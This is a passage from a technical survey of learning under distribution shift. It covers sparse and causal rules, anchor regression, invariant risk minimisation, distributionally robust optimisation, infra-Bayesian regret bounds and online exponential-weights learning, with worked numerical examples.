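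| Guarantee for halfspaces | Best known running time | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| ε, with the right halfspace in the class | d^O(log(1/ε)) | d^Ω̃(log(1/ε)) |
| λ + opt + ε | d^Õ(1/ε²) | d^Ω̃(log(1/ε)) |
| SMA(h) ≤ ε, hence λ + ε | d^Õ(1/ε²) | d^Ω(1/ε) |

The number of examples needed depends on the Rademacher complexity of H, which measures how well its rules can match random labels. If m inputs from P are each labelled −1 or +1 by a fair coin flip, the Rademacher complexity R_m is the expected size of the strongest average correlation, positive or negative, between the labels and the predictions of a rule in H. For a class containing only the two constant rules, R_m is about 0.8/√m, or 0.008 for 10,000 inputs. For a class that can label almost every sample in every possible way, it stays at 1.

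If R_m is at most ε, the number of examples needed for a shift multiaccuracy error of order ε is at most m times a polynomial in 1/ε. If R_m is above a constant times ε, m is at least of order 1/ε², and H contains the constant rules and the opposite of each of its rules, then every learner needs at least on the order of √m examples. The proof builds on *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026), which analyses how to check that every rule in a class has nearly the same average prediction under two distributions. The lower bound applies even when the right rule is in H. Agnostic learning under a known P sometimes needs far fewer examples, so the extra examples can be needed entirely for checking the test inputs.

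### Changed labels

No test of the inputs can detect a change in the labels. Suppose every label is reversed while the inputs keep their distribution, as in the earlier example. Completeness then requires the learner to accept, and a rule with a low training error is wrong on nearly every test input. A learner that abstains on single inputs has the same problem, because its low rejection rate under P means it predicts on nearly all the test inputs.

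This is consistent with the misspecified guarantee because λ is 1. Klivans and colleagues use the example to prove that the λ term is unavoidable. If H contains the opposite of each of its rules, no learner can guarantee a bound of cλ + ε for any fixed c < 1 once ε is small enough.

If a spam filter's owner decides to start reading newsletters, the correct label for those messages changes even though their text stays the same. Only labels collected after the change can reveal this. If the owner now disagrees with the filter on 5 per cent of messages, checking 100 random ones by hand will find at least one disagreement with probability above 99 per cent.

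## Do rules that use few features, or only causes, carry over to new conditions?

When test inputs differ from all the training inputs, rules that fit the training data perfectly can still disagree on the test inputs. The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed this problem in 1946 with an invented word. In the version that Aaronson and colleagues use, "grue" means green until 1 January 2030 and blue thereafter. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. This evidence fits "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two rules predict different colours from 2030 on.

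The same problem arises with the photographs whose corner pixel is always red. The rule "cat" corresponds to green, and the rule "cat XOR yellow pixel", which swaps its answers if the pixel is yellow, corresponds to grue. Both rules give the same answers whenever the pixel is red, so more data of the same kind cannot separate them. The learner needs some other reason to prefer one, and the no-free-lunch theorems imply that no preference suits every problem.

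### Rules that use few features

A common answer is Occam's razor, which favours the simpler rule. Aaronson and colleagues measure simplicity by counting the features a rule uses. A rule is k-sparse if its answer depends on at most k of an input's n_f features. If "looks like a cat" counts as one feature, the rule "cat" uses one feature and "cat XOR yellow pixel" uses two.

Suppose the true rule f is k-sparse, and the learner outputs any k-sparse rule h in its class that fits every training example. Let d be the VC dimension of the class once the k features are fixed. Up to a logarithmic factor, the number of examples needed is of order

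(d + k ln n_f)/ε.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, err_Q(h) ≤ ε for every test distribution Q that matches P on the features that f or h uses. At most 2k features have to match, and the others can change in any way.

1. There are at most n_f^k ways to choose the features, so the k-sparse rules are a union of at most n_f^k classes of VC dimension d. Such a union has VC dimension at most 4d + 10k ln n_f, and the PAC bound gives err_P(h) ≤ ε.
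2. Whether h and f disagree on an input depends only on the features that at least one of them uses.
3. These features have the same joint distribution under P and Q, so h and f disagree equally often under both, and err_Q(h) = err_P(h).

Ignoring constants, searching a million features for the right five adds only 5 ln(1,000,000), or about 69, to the numerator, and searching ten million adds about 81. If the match is only approximate, the sample size grows by a factor of about 1/r, where r is the ε-weight ratio for the features in use.

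A learned rule h can fail even when P and Q match on the features of the true rule f. Suppose f is "cat" and k = 2. The learner may output "cat XOR yellow pixel", which is always wrong if every test photograph has a yellow pixel, even if cats are as common as in training. The learner can use unlabelled test inputs to check whether the features of h have shifted, but it doesn't know which features f uses.

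If no sparse rule is exactly right, ERM over the k-sparse rules satisfies

err_Q(h) ≤ (opt + λ)/r + ε,

and the sample size grows as 1/(rε)². Here r covers the features used by h or by h*, the sparse rule with the smallest joint error λ. When these features match exactly, r is 1 and the bound equals the discrepancy bound for ERM with a discrepancy of zero. With opt at 0.02 and λ at 0.05, the test error is at most 7 per cent plus ε. With r = 1/2, it is at most 14 per cent plus ε.

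The learner still cannot estimate λ. Suppose it predicts colour from the kind of stone and the date. Half of the stones are emeralds and half are sapphires, and in 2030 the two kinds swap colours. For any rule that uses only one of these features, the error before 2030 and the error after it add up to 1, so λ is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing.

Aaronson and colleagues also tested sparsity on census data. They trained logistic regression to predict which Californians earn more than $50,000, varied a penalty so that the model used between 8 and about 700 columns of data, and tested it on Texans. With 100 or more columns, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two labels) stayed between 87.5 and 87.8 per cent on held-out Californians. In Texas it peaked at 86.8 per cent with about 100 columns and fell to 77.3 per cent with about 700. The weaker penalty on the size of the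 coefficients may also have done harm, because accuracy in Texas fell by more than 5 points when the number of columns rose only from 672 to 702.

### The choice of features

Goodman's reply to Occam's razor was that "grue" seems complicated only because English has simple words for green and blue. Speakers whose basic words were "grue" and "bleen" (blue until 2030 and green thereafter) would have to define green as "grue until 2030 and bleen thereafter". Similarly, a data set could record the pixel's colour and the value of "cat XOR yellow pixel". The rule that swaps its answers when the pixel is yellow would then use one feature, and "cat" would use two. The sparsity theorem would still be true, but preferring sparse rules would lead to the wrong one. A preference for sparse rules therefore depends on an assumption about the world, which is made when the features are chosen.

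Aaronson and colleagues accept that some features must be privileged, and suggest that these come from experience, for instance through separate channels for sight and sound. They also reduce the dependence on particular features by considering rules that use only k weighted sums of the features. Rotating the coordinates does not change k. The theorem also holds for these rules if P and Q match on all the weighted sums that the true rule and the learned rule use.

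This flexibility requires far more data. The VC dimension now grows in proportion to n_f instead of its logarithm, so with five weighted sums of a million features, the term that was 69 becomes about 5 million. Some growth of this kind is unavoidable, because even halfspaces through the origin, which use a single weighted sum, have VC dimension n_f. A finite VC dimension also requires limits on what rules can do with the sums, because it is infinite even for rules that apply one fixed function, which keeps alternating between 0 and 1, to a single weighted sum.

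Using weighted sums only partly answers Goodman's objection, because replacing "cat" with "cat XOR yellow pixel" is not a linear change. Even grue can be written as a rule with one weighted sum. Suppose time runs from year 0 to year 100, the colour changes at year 60, and each stone's score is the year, plus 100 if the stone is an emerald. The rule "green if the score is at least 60 and below 160" then calls emeralds green before year 60 and blue from then on, and sapphires blue before year 60 and green from then on. Allowing only one cut-off on the score would exclude this rule, but that is another assumption.

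### Rules that use only causes

A learner can compare data from several environments, such as regions, hospitals or experiments, to look for stable relations instead of assuming them in advance. Suppose it predicts a region's grain harvest from rainfall and lorry traffic, all measured as deviations from their averages. The harvest equals rainfall plus noise of variance 1. Traffic equals g times the harvest plus noise of variance 1, where g depends on how much of the grain goes by road. In region A, g is 1 and rainfall has variance 1. In region B, g is 2 and rainfall has variance 4.

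In region A, the best linear rule gives rainfall and traffic weights of 0.5 each and has a mean squared error of 0.5, compared with 1 for the rule that uses only rainfall. In a new region with the same rainfall distribution but g = 5, the first rule's error rises to 6.5, while the rainfall-only rule's error is still 1.

In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) use differences between conditions to find causes. Their method relies on a target's relation to its direct causes staying the same when interventions change variables other than the target.

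1. For every subset of the inputs, test whether regressing the target on that subset gives the same coefficients and the same distribution of errors in all environments.
2. Keep the subsets that pass.
3. Output the inputs that all of these subsets have in common.

| Inputs used | Region A | Region B | Same relation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Harvest variance 2 | Harvest variance 5 | No |
| Rainfall | Slope 1, error 1 | Slope 1, error 1 | Yes |
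| Traffic | Slope 0.67 | Slope 0.48 | No |
| Both | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights 0.2 and 0.4 | No |

Only rainfall passes, so the method outputs rainfall. If each test wrongly rejects a stable subset with probability at most α, the output contains only direct causes with probability at least 1 − α. This holds because the full set of direct causes passes with at least that probability, and when it passes, the output is a subset of it. The basic version assumes that nothing intervenes on the target and that no hidden variable affects both the target and its causes.

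The output may omit causes, or be empty. If rainfall had the same distribution in both regions, so would the harvest. The empty subset would then pass and the output would be empty, as it always is in the limit of unlimited data from a single environment. In linear Gaussian models, intervening separately on every input is enough to reveal all the causes, and Peters and colleagues give cases in which one intervention is enough. The search also takes a lot of computation, since 20 inputs have about a million subsets.

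In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) assume that covariate shift holds for some subset of the inputs, meaning that the target's distribution given that subset is the same in training and test. They show that, in a linear model, regressing on this subset is then minimax, so no other rule has a smaller worst-case error.

1. The target is a linear function of the subset plus noise of variance σ². A rule that predicts with this function has error σ² in every environment that preserves the relation.
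2. In one such environment, all the other inputs are pure noise, and no rule can have an error below σ².
3. Every rule therefore has a worst-case error of at least σ².

The invariant rule can also have a lower error on average than a regression on the pooled data. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove this for a model like the one for the harvest, where g varies at random between regions with mean zero. If the mean is not zero, the result also requires g to vary enough. They stress that one cannot tell from the training data whether the relation will hold in the test, so this has to be assumed, and they doubt that anything useful can be proved without such an assumption.

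### Protection against shifts of limited size

Guarding against every possible intervention is unnecessarily cautious if only small ones occur. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, illustrate this with an input X and a target Y that share a hidden influence H:

X = shift + H + noise, and Y = X + 2H + noise.

H and the two noise terms are independent with variance 1. In training, the shift is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the learner knows which, perhaps because the data come from two laboratories. This known variable is the anchor. If the test shift is v, predicting Y by bX has mean squared error

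(1 − b)²v² + (3 − b)² + (1 − b)² + 1.

The causal slope is b = 1, because raising X by one unit raises Y by one unit. This slope has an error of 5 for every v. The error of any other slope grows without limit as v does, so the causal slope is minimax under arbitrary interventions on X. Least squares gives b = 1.67, which has a lower error under small shifts because X also carries information about H.

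Anchor regression is a compromise between least squares and the causal slope. It splits the prediction error into a part that the anchor predicts and a remainder, and minimises the mean square of the remainder plus γ times the mean square of the anchor's part. In the example, the anchor's part has mean square (1 − b)², so this objective equals the mean squared error under a shift of √γ. Minimising it gives the smallest worst-case error over all shifts up to that size. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove the same equality for linear models in general, provided the shifts are in directions in which the anchor moved the variables in training. Setting γ = 1 gives least squares, and as γ grows the slope in this example approaches the causal one.

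| Mean squared error | No shift | Shift of 1, as in training | Shift of 2.24 | Shift of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares (b = 1.67) | 3.22 | 3.67 | 5.44 | 14.33 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 5 (b = 1.29) | 4.02 | 4.10 | 4.43 | 6.06 |
| Causal slope (b = 1) | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The causal slope beats least squares only for shifts above 2, and it beats anchor regression only for shifts above about 3.5. The causal slope also gives no protection if the hidden variable H shifts. If H rises by 3 and X has no shift of its own, the error is 41 for the causal slope and about 19 for least squares. Anchor regression can protect against a shift in H, but only if the anchor also moved H in training.

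### Invariant risk minimisation

These methods need inputs that are meaningful variables, but a single pixel is neither a cause nor an effect of a photograph's label. In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Martin Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed learning the features as well. Their method chooses features and a classifier to minimise the average loss over the training environments, subject to the constraint that the same classifier is optimal for those features in every environment. This problem is hard to solve, so in practice the constraint is replaced with a penalty for each environment, equal to the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the classifier's weights. The penalty is zero where the weights are optimal. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) notes that the original paper's main theorem covers linear features and classifiers, and requires sufficiently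 diverse environments.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, studied how many environments invariant risk minimisation needs. In their model, some hidden features have the same relation to the label everywhere, and d_e "environmental" features have averages that vary between environments. The learner observes a mixture of all these features, with unlimited data from each of E environments. If the mixture is linear, the method finds the best invariant predictor when E > d_e, under mild conditions, so 1,000 environmental features require 1,001 environments. If E ≤ d_e and the environments' averages are linearly independent, some predictor that uses environmental features satisfies the invariance constraint and has a lower training loss, so the method selects it over the invariant predictor.

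For example, suppose photographs of cows and camels have two environmental features, greenness and brightness, each with variance 1. For cows, they average 1 and 3 in one environment and 3 and 1 in another. For camels, the averages have the opposite signs. The sum of the two features averages 4 for cows in both environments and has the same variance, so the same classifier based on the sum is optimal in both, and the sum appears to be an invariant feature. In a third environment where both features average 1 for cows, the sum averages 2, so it is not invariant. Each environment adds one equation that such a combination must satisfy, and when there are more environments than environmental features, generally no combination can satisfy them all.

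When the features are mixed non-linearly, even this count gives no protection. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features on inputs near the training environments and behaves like ERM's predictor everywhere else. With 1,000 environmental features, it can match the best invariant predictor on all but about one in 10^54 training inputs, so its penalty is negligible. In a test environment far from all the training ones, it behaves like ERM's predictor on nearly every input. If the relation between the environmental features and the label also reverses strongly enough, it is wrong at least about 97 per cent of the time.

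This is Goodman's problem again, with unfamiliar environments in place of future dates. Training environments that covered the space of possible environments would solve it, but Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that we could then expect ERM to do just as well. They prove that such predictors exist and score well in training, but not that a real training procedure would find one.

### What each approach has to assume

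| Approach | What the learner needs | What must hold in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse rules | A list of features in which the true rule is sparse | The features used by the true and learned rules keep their joint distribution |
| Regression on causes | Measured causes, and enough different environments to identify them | The target keeps its relation to its causes |
| Anchor regression | Linear relations and an anchor that varies in training | Shifts stay within the directions and size allowed for |
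| Invariant risk minimisation | Linear features and more environments than environmental features | The label keeps its relation to the invariant features |

Choosing a rule that uses few features can give a different result from choosing one that uses only causes. If a learner may use only one input to predict the harvest, lorry traffic is more accurate in both regions, with errors of 0.67 and 0.24 against 1 for rainfall. In the new region with g = 5, region A's traffic rule has an error of 11.3, while the rainfall rule's error is still 1. A learner with data only from region A would have no statistical reason to reject traffic, but comparing the two regions would show that the slope for traffic changes.

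## What is gained by guarding against a whole set of distributions?

Anchor regression minimises the worst-case error over shifts of limited size in known directions. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) does the same over any set of distributions the learner chooses, usually all those within some distance of P. DRO picks the rule whose largest expected loss over the set is smallest. If the test distribution Q belongs to the set, the rule's expected loss under Q cannot exceed that largest value, whether or not H contains the right rule.

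### Subpopulations and variance

Suppose a rule errs on 5 per cent of P, and the test examples come from an unknown subpopulation that makes up at least a tenth of P.

1. Restricting P to such a subpopulation makes no example more than ten times likelier than before.
2. The errors have probability 0.05 under P, so they have probability at most 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 in the subpopulation.
3. A subpopulation that consists of all the errors and an equal share of correctly labelled examples reaches this limit.

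The bound therefore covers every subpopulation of that size, including ones nobody has thought of. It is the density-ratio bound with C = 10, applied to inputs together with their labels. It doesn't assume covariate shift, so it also covers a group in which the same inputs have different labels, provided the group was part of P.

Another common set is a chi-squared ball, which contains every Q for which the average of (Q/P − 1)² under P is at most ρ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the largest expected loss over this ball is at most

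average loss under P + √(ρ × variance of the loss under P),

with equality if ρ is small enough. For example, one predictor loses 0.3 on every example, and another loses 1 on a quarter of examples and nothing on the rest. The second has the lower average, 0.25, but its loss has a standard deviation of 0.43. With ρ = 0.04 its worst case is 0.34, so the robust learner chooses the predictor with the constant loss.

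In 2021, John Duchi, Hongseok Namkoong and Peter Glynn extended this variance formula to a family of divergences, as an approximation for large samples. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, point out that most generalisation bounds for DRO require the radius of the set to shrink to zero as n grows. Such bounds cover the risk of an unrepresentative sample, but not a shift that persists however much data the learner has.

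The distributions in a divergence ball only reweight examples that can occur under P. A Wasserstein ball also includes distributions with new examples, because it contains every distribution reachable from P by moving examples an average distance of at most r.

### Three objections

The guarantee covers Q only if Q is in the set, and the training data do not show how large the set must be. Choosing a very large set to be safe leads to overly conservative predictors. With ρ = 1 in the example above, the robust learner would choose a predictor that loses 0.6 on every example over the one that loses 0.25 on average, because the second one's worst case is now 0.68.

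Another problem is that the robust rule may be the same as the ordinary one. With zero-one loss, the worst error over subpopulations that make up at least a tenth of P is ten times err_P(h), up to a maximum of 1, so the rule with the smallest err_P(h) also has the smallest worst-case error. The same is true of any divergence ball. Reweighting can raise the error only by putting more weight on the examples the rule gets wrong, and the size of the increase depends only on their total probability under P. The guarantee is still valid, but minimising the worst-case error gains nothing over minimising err_P(h).

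A more specific set can avoid this problem. Suppose 90 per cent of examples come from group A and 10 per cent from group B. One rule errs on 4 per cent of A and 14 per cent of B, and another errs on 6 per cent of each. ERM picks the first rule, with an average error of 5 per cent. A learner that guards only against changes in the proportions of the two groups picks the second, whose worst-case error is 6 per cent instead of 14.

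Guarding against every distribution in a Wasserstein ball can also leave the choice unchanged. Li and colleagues note that this happens for the loss in the newsvendor problem, where a seller must order stock before knowing demand.

### Robust satisficing

A rule with a small worst-case loss may still be a poor choice for the Q that actually occurs, because another rule might do much better there. Li and colleagues therefore measure excess loss under Q itself. They compare ERM and DRO with robust satisficing, which Long and colleagues proposed in 2023. Instead of choosing a set of distributions, the learner chooses a tolerance ε and accepts a training loss up to ε above the lowest possible. It then limits how fast the loss can grow as the distribution moves away from the data, by picking the decision with the smallest k such that the expected loss under every distribution is at most the accepted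 level plus k times that distribution's Wasserstein distance from the training data.

Let d be the distance between P and Q, and suppose the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance. Each method's excess loss under Q is at most the sum of the two terms in its row, plus a sampling error of order 1/√n and the difference between the lowest possible losses under P and Q.

| Method | Cost of the shift | Price of robustness |
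|---|---|---|
| ERM | L × d | None |
| DRO with radius r | L × (d − r), or 0 if r ≥ d | How much the loss of P's best decision can rise within radius r |
| Robust satisficing | k × d, where k ≤ L | ε |

The smallest worst-case loss that DRO can achieve within radius r exceeds ERM's training loss by at most L × r. If the gap is that large, the bound for DRO is never better than the one for ERM. This happens in one of Li and colleagues' examples, where the learner chooses a number x between 0 and 1 and the loss is |1 − xz|, with z always 1 in training. ERM gives x = 1, and so does DRO with any radius below 1. Robust satisficing with ε = 0.6 gives x = 0.4. If z rises to 4 in the test, the loss is 0.6 for robust satisficing and 3 for the other two methods. But if z stays at 1, robust satisficing still has a loss of 0.6, while the others have none. If z falls to 0.5, its loss is 0.8 and theirs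 is 0.5.

Which robust method is better depends on what the learner knows about the shift. If it knows the shift's size d but not its direction, it can set DRO's radius r to d, which removes DRO's shift term. Li and colleagues set the tolerance for robust satisficing using the largest loss that ERM's decision could suffer within that distance. The two bounds then include nearly the same penalty for robustness, but the one for robust satisficing still has the term k × d, so DRO has the better bound. In a simulated newsvendor problem with two products and 500 random shift directions, robust satisficing had higher losses overall than both DRO and ERM. Li and colleagues let DRO guard only against changes in average demand in this experiment, because otherwise it would have coincided with ERM.

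If the learner knows the direction of the shift but must guess its size, robust satisficing has the better bound when the guess is at most 1 − k/L times the true size. For example, if k is half of L, the guess must be at most half the true size. When the guess is too high, DRO's shift term is zero, but guarding against the larger shift adds more to its bound, so the bounds don't show which method is better.

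In a simulation of ten stores that order stock before an increase in demand, robust satisficing had lower costs than DRO when the guess was far too low. When the guess was too high and early orders were cheap, DRO ordered so much stock that it cost more than either alternative. When early orders were expensive, DRO could do better than robust satisficing. Both methods therefore need information about the shift that the training data do not contain, and even with some of it they can do worse than ERM.

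### Hypotheses that say only part of what happens

Sets of distributions can also help when the model is wrong. As the coin examples showed, a Bayesian whose models are all false can become confident in a bad one. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed, replaces each model with a convex set of distributions, known as a credal set. A hypothesis of this kind is true if its set contains the real distribution, so it can be true without specifying that distribution completely.

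*Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Appel and Kosoy, writing as Diffractor and Vanessa, 2020) gives the example hypothesis "every other bit is a 0". If a sequence's even bits are all 0, this hypothesis is true whatever the odd bits are. An ordinary probability model has to assign probabilities to the odd bits too, and could get them wrong. In AXRP's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy credits the use of sets to imprecise probability theory, a field mainly of interest to decision theorists and economists.

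Under the maximin rule, the learner works out each action's lowest expected reward over the set and picks the action whose lowest value is highest. Suppose that before each bit the learner can bet on 0, bet on 1 or pass. A correct bet earns 1, a wrong one earns nothing, and passing earns 0.6. Under the hypothesis about even bits, betting on 0 before an even bit guarantees 1. Before an odd bit, either bet could earn nothing, so the learner passes. This guarantees an average of 0.8 per bit, which is the maximin value of the hypothesis.

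*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* uses a bet to show how the maximin rule can protect a learner. An opponent, Omega, asks one of two yes-or-no questions, and the answer to each is "yes" with probability 1/2. The learner can refuse to bet, or bet on an answer and win $1.10 if it is right or lose $1 if it is wrong. A Bayesian who thinks that Omega's choice of question is unrelated to the bet expects to gain 5 cents. But Omega can predict the answers and the bets, and asks a question that the Bayesian will get wrong whenever there is one. The Bayesian wins only if it would have been right on both questions, which has probability 1/4, so it loses 47.5 cents on average. An infra-Bayesian learner refuses to bet if its set of distributions allows every way of choosing the question, because the worst-case expected value is negative for betting and zero for refusing.

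Updating a set on new evidence is harder than updating a single distribution. In an example from Diffractor and Vanessa, a learner sees the result of a fair coin toss and then says "heads" or "tails". In one environment, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the other, it earns 0.5 after tails whatever it says, while after heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". Before the toss, the best plan is to say "tails" every time, which guarantees an average of 0.5, compared with 0.25 for naming the side that came up.

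Suppose the coin lands heads and the learner only updates both environments. Either answer could now earn 0 or 1, so the learner has no reason to keep to its plan. To stay consistent, it has to remember the average reward each environment would have given from the tails branch, 0.5 in one and 0.25 in the other. Infra-Bayesianism therefore adds this information to the sets.

### Regret against a set

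Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, prove guarantees for a learner that repeatedly chooses an action, sees the outcome and receives a reward between 0 and 1. Each hypothesis M assigns a convex set of outcome distributions to every action. Over T rounds, the regret against M is

T × (maximin value of M) − expected total reward,

taken in the worst environment consistent with M. In every round the environment may choose any distribution in the set, and its choice can depend on everything that has happened so far. The guarantee therefore survives changes in the distribution as well as incomplete hypotheses, as long as M itself remains true.

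Appel and Kosoy compare the learner with the maximin value instead of the best fixed choice in hindsight, because in some problems with many steps, every learner's ordinary regret grows exponentially with the number of steps.

Several hypotheses can be true at once. In the betting example, "the bits can be anything" is also true, with a maximin value of 0.6. A learner with low regret against both hypotheses earns at least about 0.8 per bit in the long run, because low regret requires it to match the highest maximin value of any true hypothesis. It is less conservative than a DRO learner with one large set, since it assumes the worst only about what no true hypothesis in its class rules out. But if the odd bits are all 1 and no hypothesis in the class specifies this, the learner may keep earning 0.8 when it could have earned 1.

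Their algorithm repeats three steps.

1. An estimator predicts a distribution of outcomes for each action.
2. The learner chooses the probabilities of its actions. It keeps small the amount by which the maximin value of any hypothesis that nearly fits the predictions can exceed the predicted reward.
3. After seeing the outcome, it updates the estimator and sets aside any hypothesis that has differed too much from the predictions so far.

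The regret is at most 2T times the worst-case gap from step 2, plus the total amount by which the predictions overstate the reward, plus 2Tδ, where δ is the permitted chance that the estimator fails. The gap, a version of the "decision-estimation coefficient", measures how hard it is both to earn rewards and to learn which hypotheses are true.

For a finite class, the estimator works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's prediction is far from the hypothesis's set of distributions. The odds keep the bettors' total wealth constant, so no bettor can keep winning for long. With 2^20 hypotheses, 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.01, the squared Hellinger distances between the predictions and the set of any true hypothesis add up to at most about 19.

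Predictions that are accurate in this sense can still be too optimistic. If a true hypothesis is only that an action earns at least 0.7, a prediction of 0.9 is consistent with it even when the action earns 0.8. The market therefore includes a pessimistic bettor, who profits when rewards fall short of the predictions. In the same example, including this bettor limits the total overstatement to about 470, or 0.047 per round.

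Appel and Kosoy show that if the gap shrinks as a power of the estimation error, and a good enough estimator exists, regret grows no faster than T raised to some power less than 1. If the gap shrinks more slowly than every power, no algorithm can achieve this. Between these results, the upper and lower bounds do not match. In one case, the upper bound grows as T^(3/4) and the lower bound as √T.

Appel and Kosoy also apply the theory to multi-step problems in which an adversary chooses from a set of possible next states. With S states and A actions, the regret over T episodes grows as √(S³AT), ignoring logarithms and the length of an episode. The best earlier bound grew as (SA)^(1/3) T^(2/3). If we also ignore constants, the new bound is smaller only when T exceeds S⁷A, which is 50 million episodes for ten states and five actions. The algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave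 open whether an efficient one can achieve √T regret.

### How much do the guarantees rule out?

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023) argues that low regret of this kind still permits foolish behaviour. In its main example, the learner chooses between two actions, X and Y, in each round. It loses 10 if the observed bit is 1, and a further 1 if it played Y. Its actions do not affect the bits, so X is always better. Each hypothesis gives only a range for the probability of a 1, and that range is the same in every round.

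One learner plays Y while the bits follow the pattern 010101… and switches permanently to X once the pattern breaks. It has low regret against every hypothesis in the class. If a hypothesis keeps the probability of a 1 below 99 per cent, the pattern almost certainly breaks early. If a hypothesis allows a higher probability, the learner loses almost 10 per round when an adversary produces a 1 nearly every time, but only 6 when the adversary follows the pattern. The worst case is therefore no worse than for a learner that always plays X. But if the real bits follow the pattern, the learner loses 6 per round for ever when it could have lost 5.

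Adding the hypothesis "every other bit is 0" rules out this learner, because an adversary who obeys it would gain by following the pattern. A hypothesis can also prevent this kind of failure on more complicated patterns without describing the whole pattern. Suppose the learner plays Y only while the 1s fall exactly on the square-free numbers (those not divisible by any square above 1), which make up 60.8 per cent of positions. The hypothesis "every bit whose position is a multiple of 4 or 9 is 0" allows 1s in 66.7 per cent of positions. An adversary who keeps to the square-free numbers gives up about 0.59 per round to make the learner lose 1 by playing Y. The adversary gains overall, so the learner has high regret against the hypothesis.

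A hypothesis that covers only multiples of 4 would not be enough, because it allows 1s in 75 per cent of positions, so the adversary would give up 1.42 to gain 1. The protection a partly true hypothesis gives the learner therefore depends on how closely it limits the losses the learner cannot control.

The post illustrates the general problem with an agent that has learned that a hot stove burns. If enough good things happen that none of its hypotheses predicted, the agent does better than its guaranteed value, so it can touch the stove and still have low regret. This is hard to solve by adding hypotheses that limit the average loss from everything else, because the limit needs a time frame. A long enough run of bad luck refutes a limit that applies to every 100 rounds, while testing one that applies to the agent's whole life may take much of that life.

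One commenter on the post argues that touching the stove is exploration, which any learner needs. The critic answers that this agent has already been burned many times and should not lose its guarantee because of unrelated good luck. The commenter concedes that the regret bound does not rule out touching the stove, but expects a natural algorithm to touch it only if some plausible hypothesis predicts a benefit.

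The defender then proposes a stronger requirement, that the learner approach a policy that remains optimal when a little noise is added to the true hypothesis. This requirement fails because two hypotheses can both be true and share no optimal policy. The defender tentatively concludes that an agent with a rich enough set of hypotheses may sometimes have to touch the stove, since it can never be sure that touching it has no hidden benefit.

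The critic still considers infra-Bayesianism better equipped than classical theory for environments outside the hypothesis class, but doubts that a class detailed enough to prevent such failures would be small enough for a realistic agent. The defender finds it natural to assume that a rich and tractable set of hypotheses exists, citing the success of simple deep learning algorithms across many fields. That success makes the assumption more plausible, but a proof would still need the set itself to be specified.

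## What can be promised when the data follow no fixed distribution?

Appel and Kosoy's learner needs at least one true hypothesis about its environment, but online learning doesn't require any rule in its class to be right. In each of T rounds, the learner sees an input, predicts its label and then sees the true label. The sequence can be anything, even one that an adversary designs to cause mistakes. The guarantee limits only the learner's regret against the best fixed rule in hindsight. Adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts prediction sets round by round, also needs the true label after every prediction.

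### Exponential weights

The obvious strategy, running ERM on all past rounds before each prediction, can err in every round even when each fixed rule in H errs in only half of them. Suppose H contains only "always 0" and "always 1", the labels alternate 1, 0, 1, 0, and the learner predicts 0 when the rules are tied. The rules are tied before the first round, so the learner predicts 0 and is wrong. "Always 1" is then ahead, so the learner predicts 1 in the second round and is wrong again. This ties the rules, and the pattern repeats.

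The exponential-weights algorithm moves between rules more gradually. It gives each of N rules the weight e^(−ηL_i), where L_i is the rule's total loss so far and η is a positive learning rate. In each round it picks a rule with probability proportional to its weight and follows that rule's prediction. *Online-to-PAC Conversions* (2023) credits the regret bound to Vovk, to Littlestone and Warmuth, and to Freund and Schapire. *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts* (2012) contains a short proof, which for losses between 0 and 1 amounts to the following.

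1. The total weight starts at N. After T rounds it is at least e^(−ηL*), because the best rule, with total loss L*, contributes that much.
2. Each round multiplies the total weight by the weighted average of e^(−η × loss). If the learner's expected loss in that round is ℓ, Hoeffding's lemma shows that this factor is at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8).
3. Let L be the learner's total expected loss. Multiplying the factors together gives e^(−ηL*) ≤ N e^(−ηL + η²T/8).
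4. Taking logarithms and dividing by η gives L − L* ≤ ln N/η + ηT/8. The right side is smallest when η = √(8 ln N/T), and then

regret ≤ √(T ln N / 2).

For 10,000 rounds and 1,000 rules, the bound is about 186 extra errors, or 1.9 per cent of rounds. If the best rule errs 500 times, the learner's expected number of errors is at most 686. The learning rate η is 0.074, so a rule with 100 more errors than another has about 1/1,700 of the other's weight. A learner that doesn't know T in advance can lower η over time. *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (Chernov, 2010) proves a bound of √(T ln N) for this version, or about 263 extra errors.

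Divided by T, the regret bound is √(ln N/(2T)), the same as Sterkenburg and Grünwald's bound on ERM's expected excess risk with T independent examples. For a finite class, therefore, dropping every assumption about the data does not worsen the bound. With log loss and η = 1, exponential weights is ordinary Bayesian updating, which has an even smaller regret bound of ln(1/w_k).

### Thresholds and the Littlestone dimension

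For some infinite classes, an adversary can force an error in every round. This is true even of the class of thresholds on [0,1], whose VC dimension is only 1.

1. It presents the input 0.5 and declares the learner's prediction wrong.
2. If the true label is 1, the threshold must lie above 0.5, and the next input is 0.75. If the label is 0, the next input is 0.25.
3. It continues in this way, always presenting the midpoint of the interval in which the threshold can still lie.

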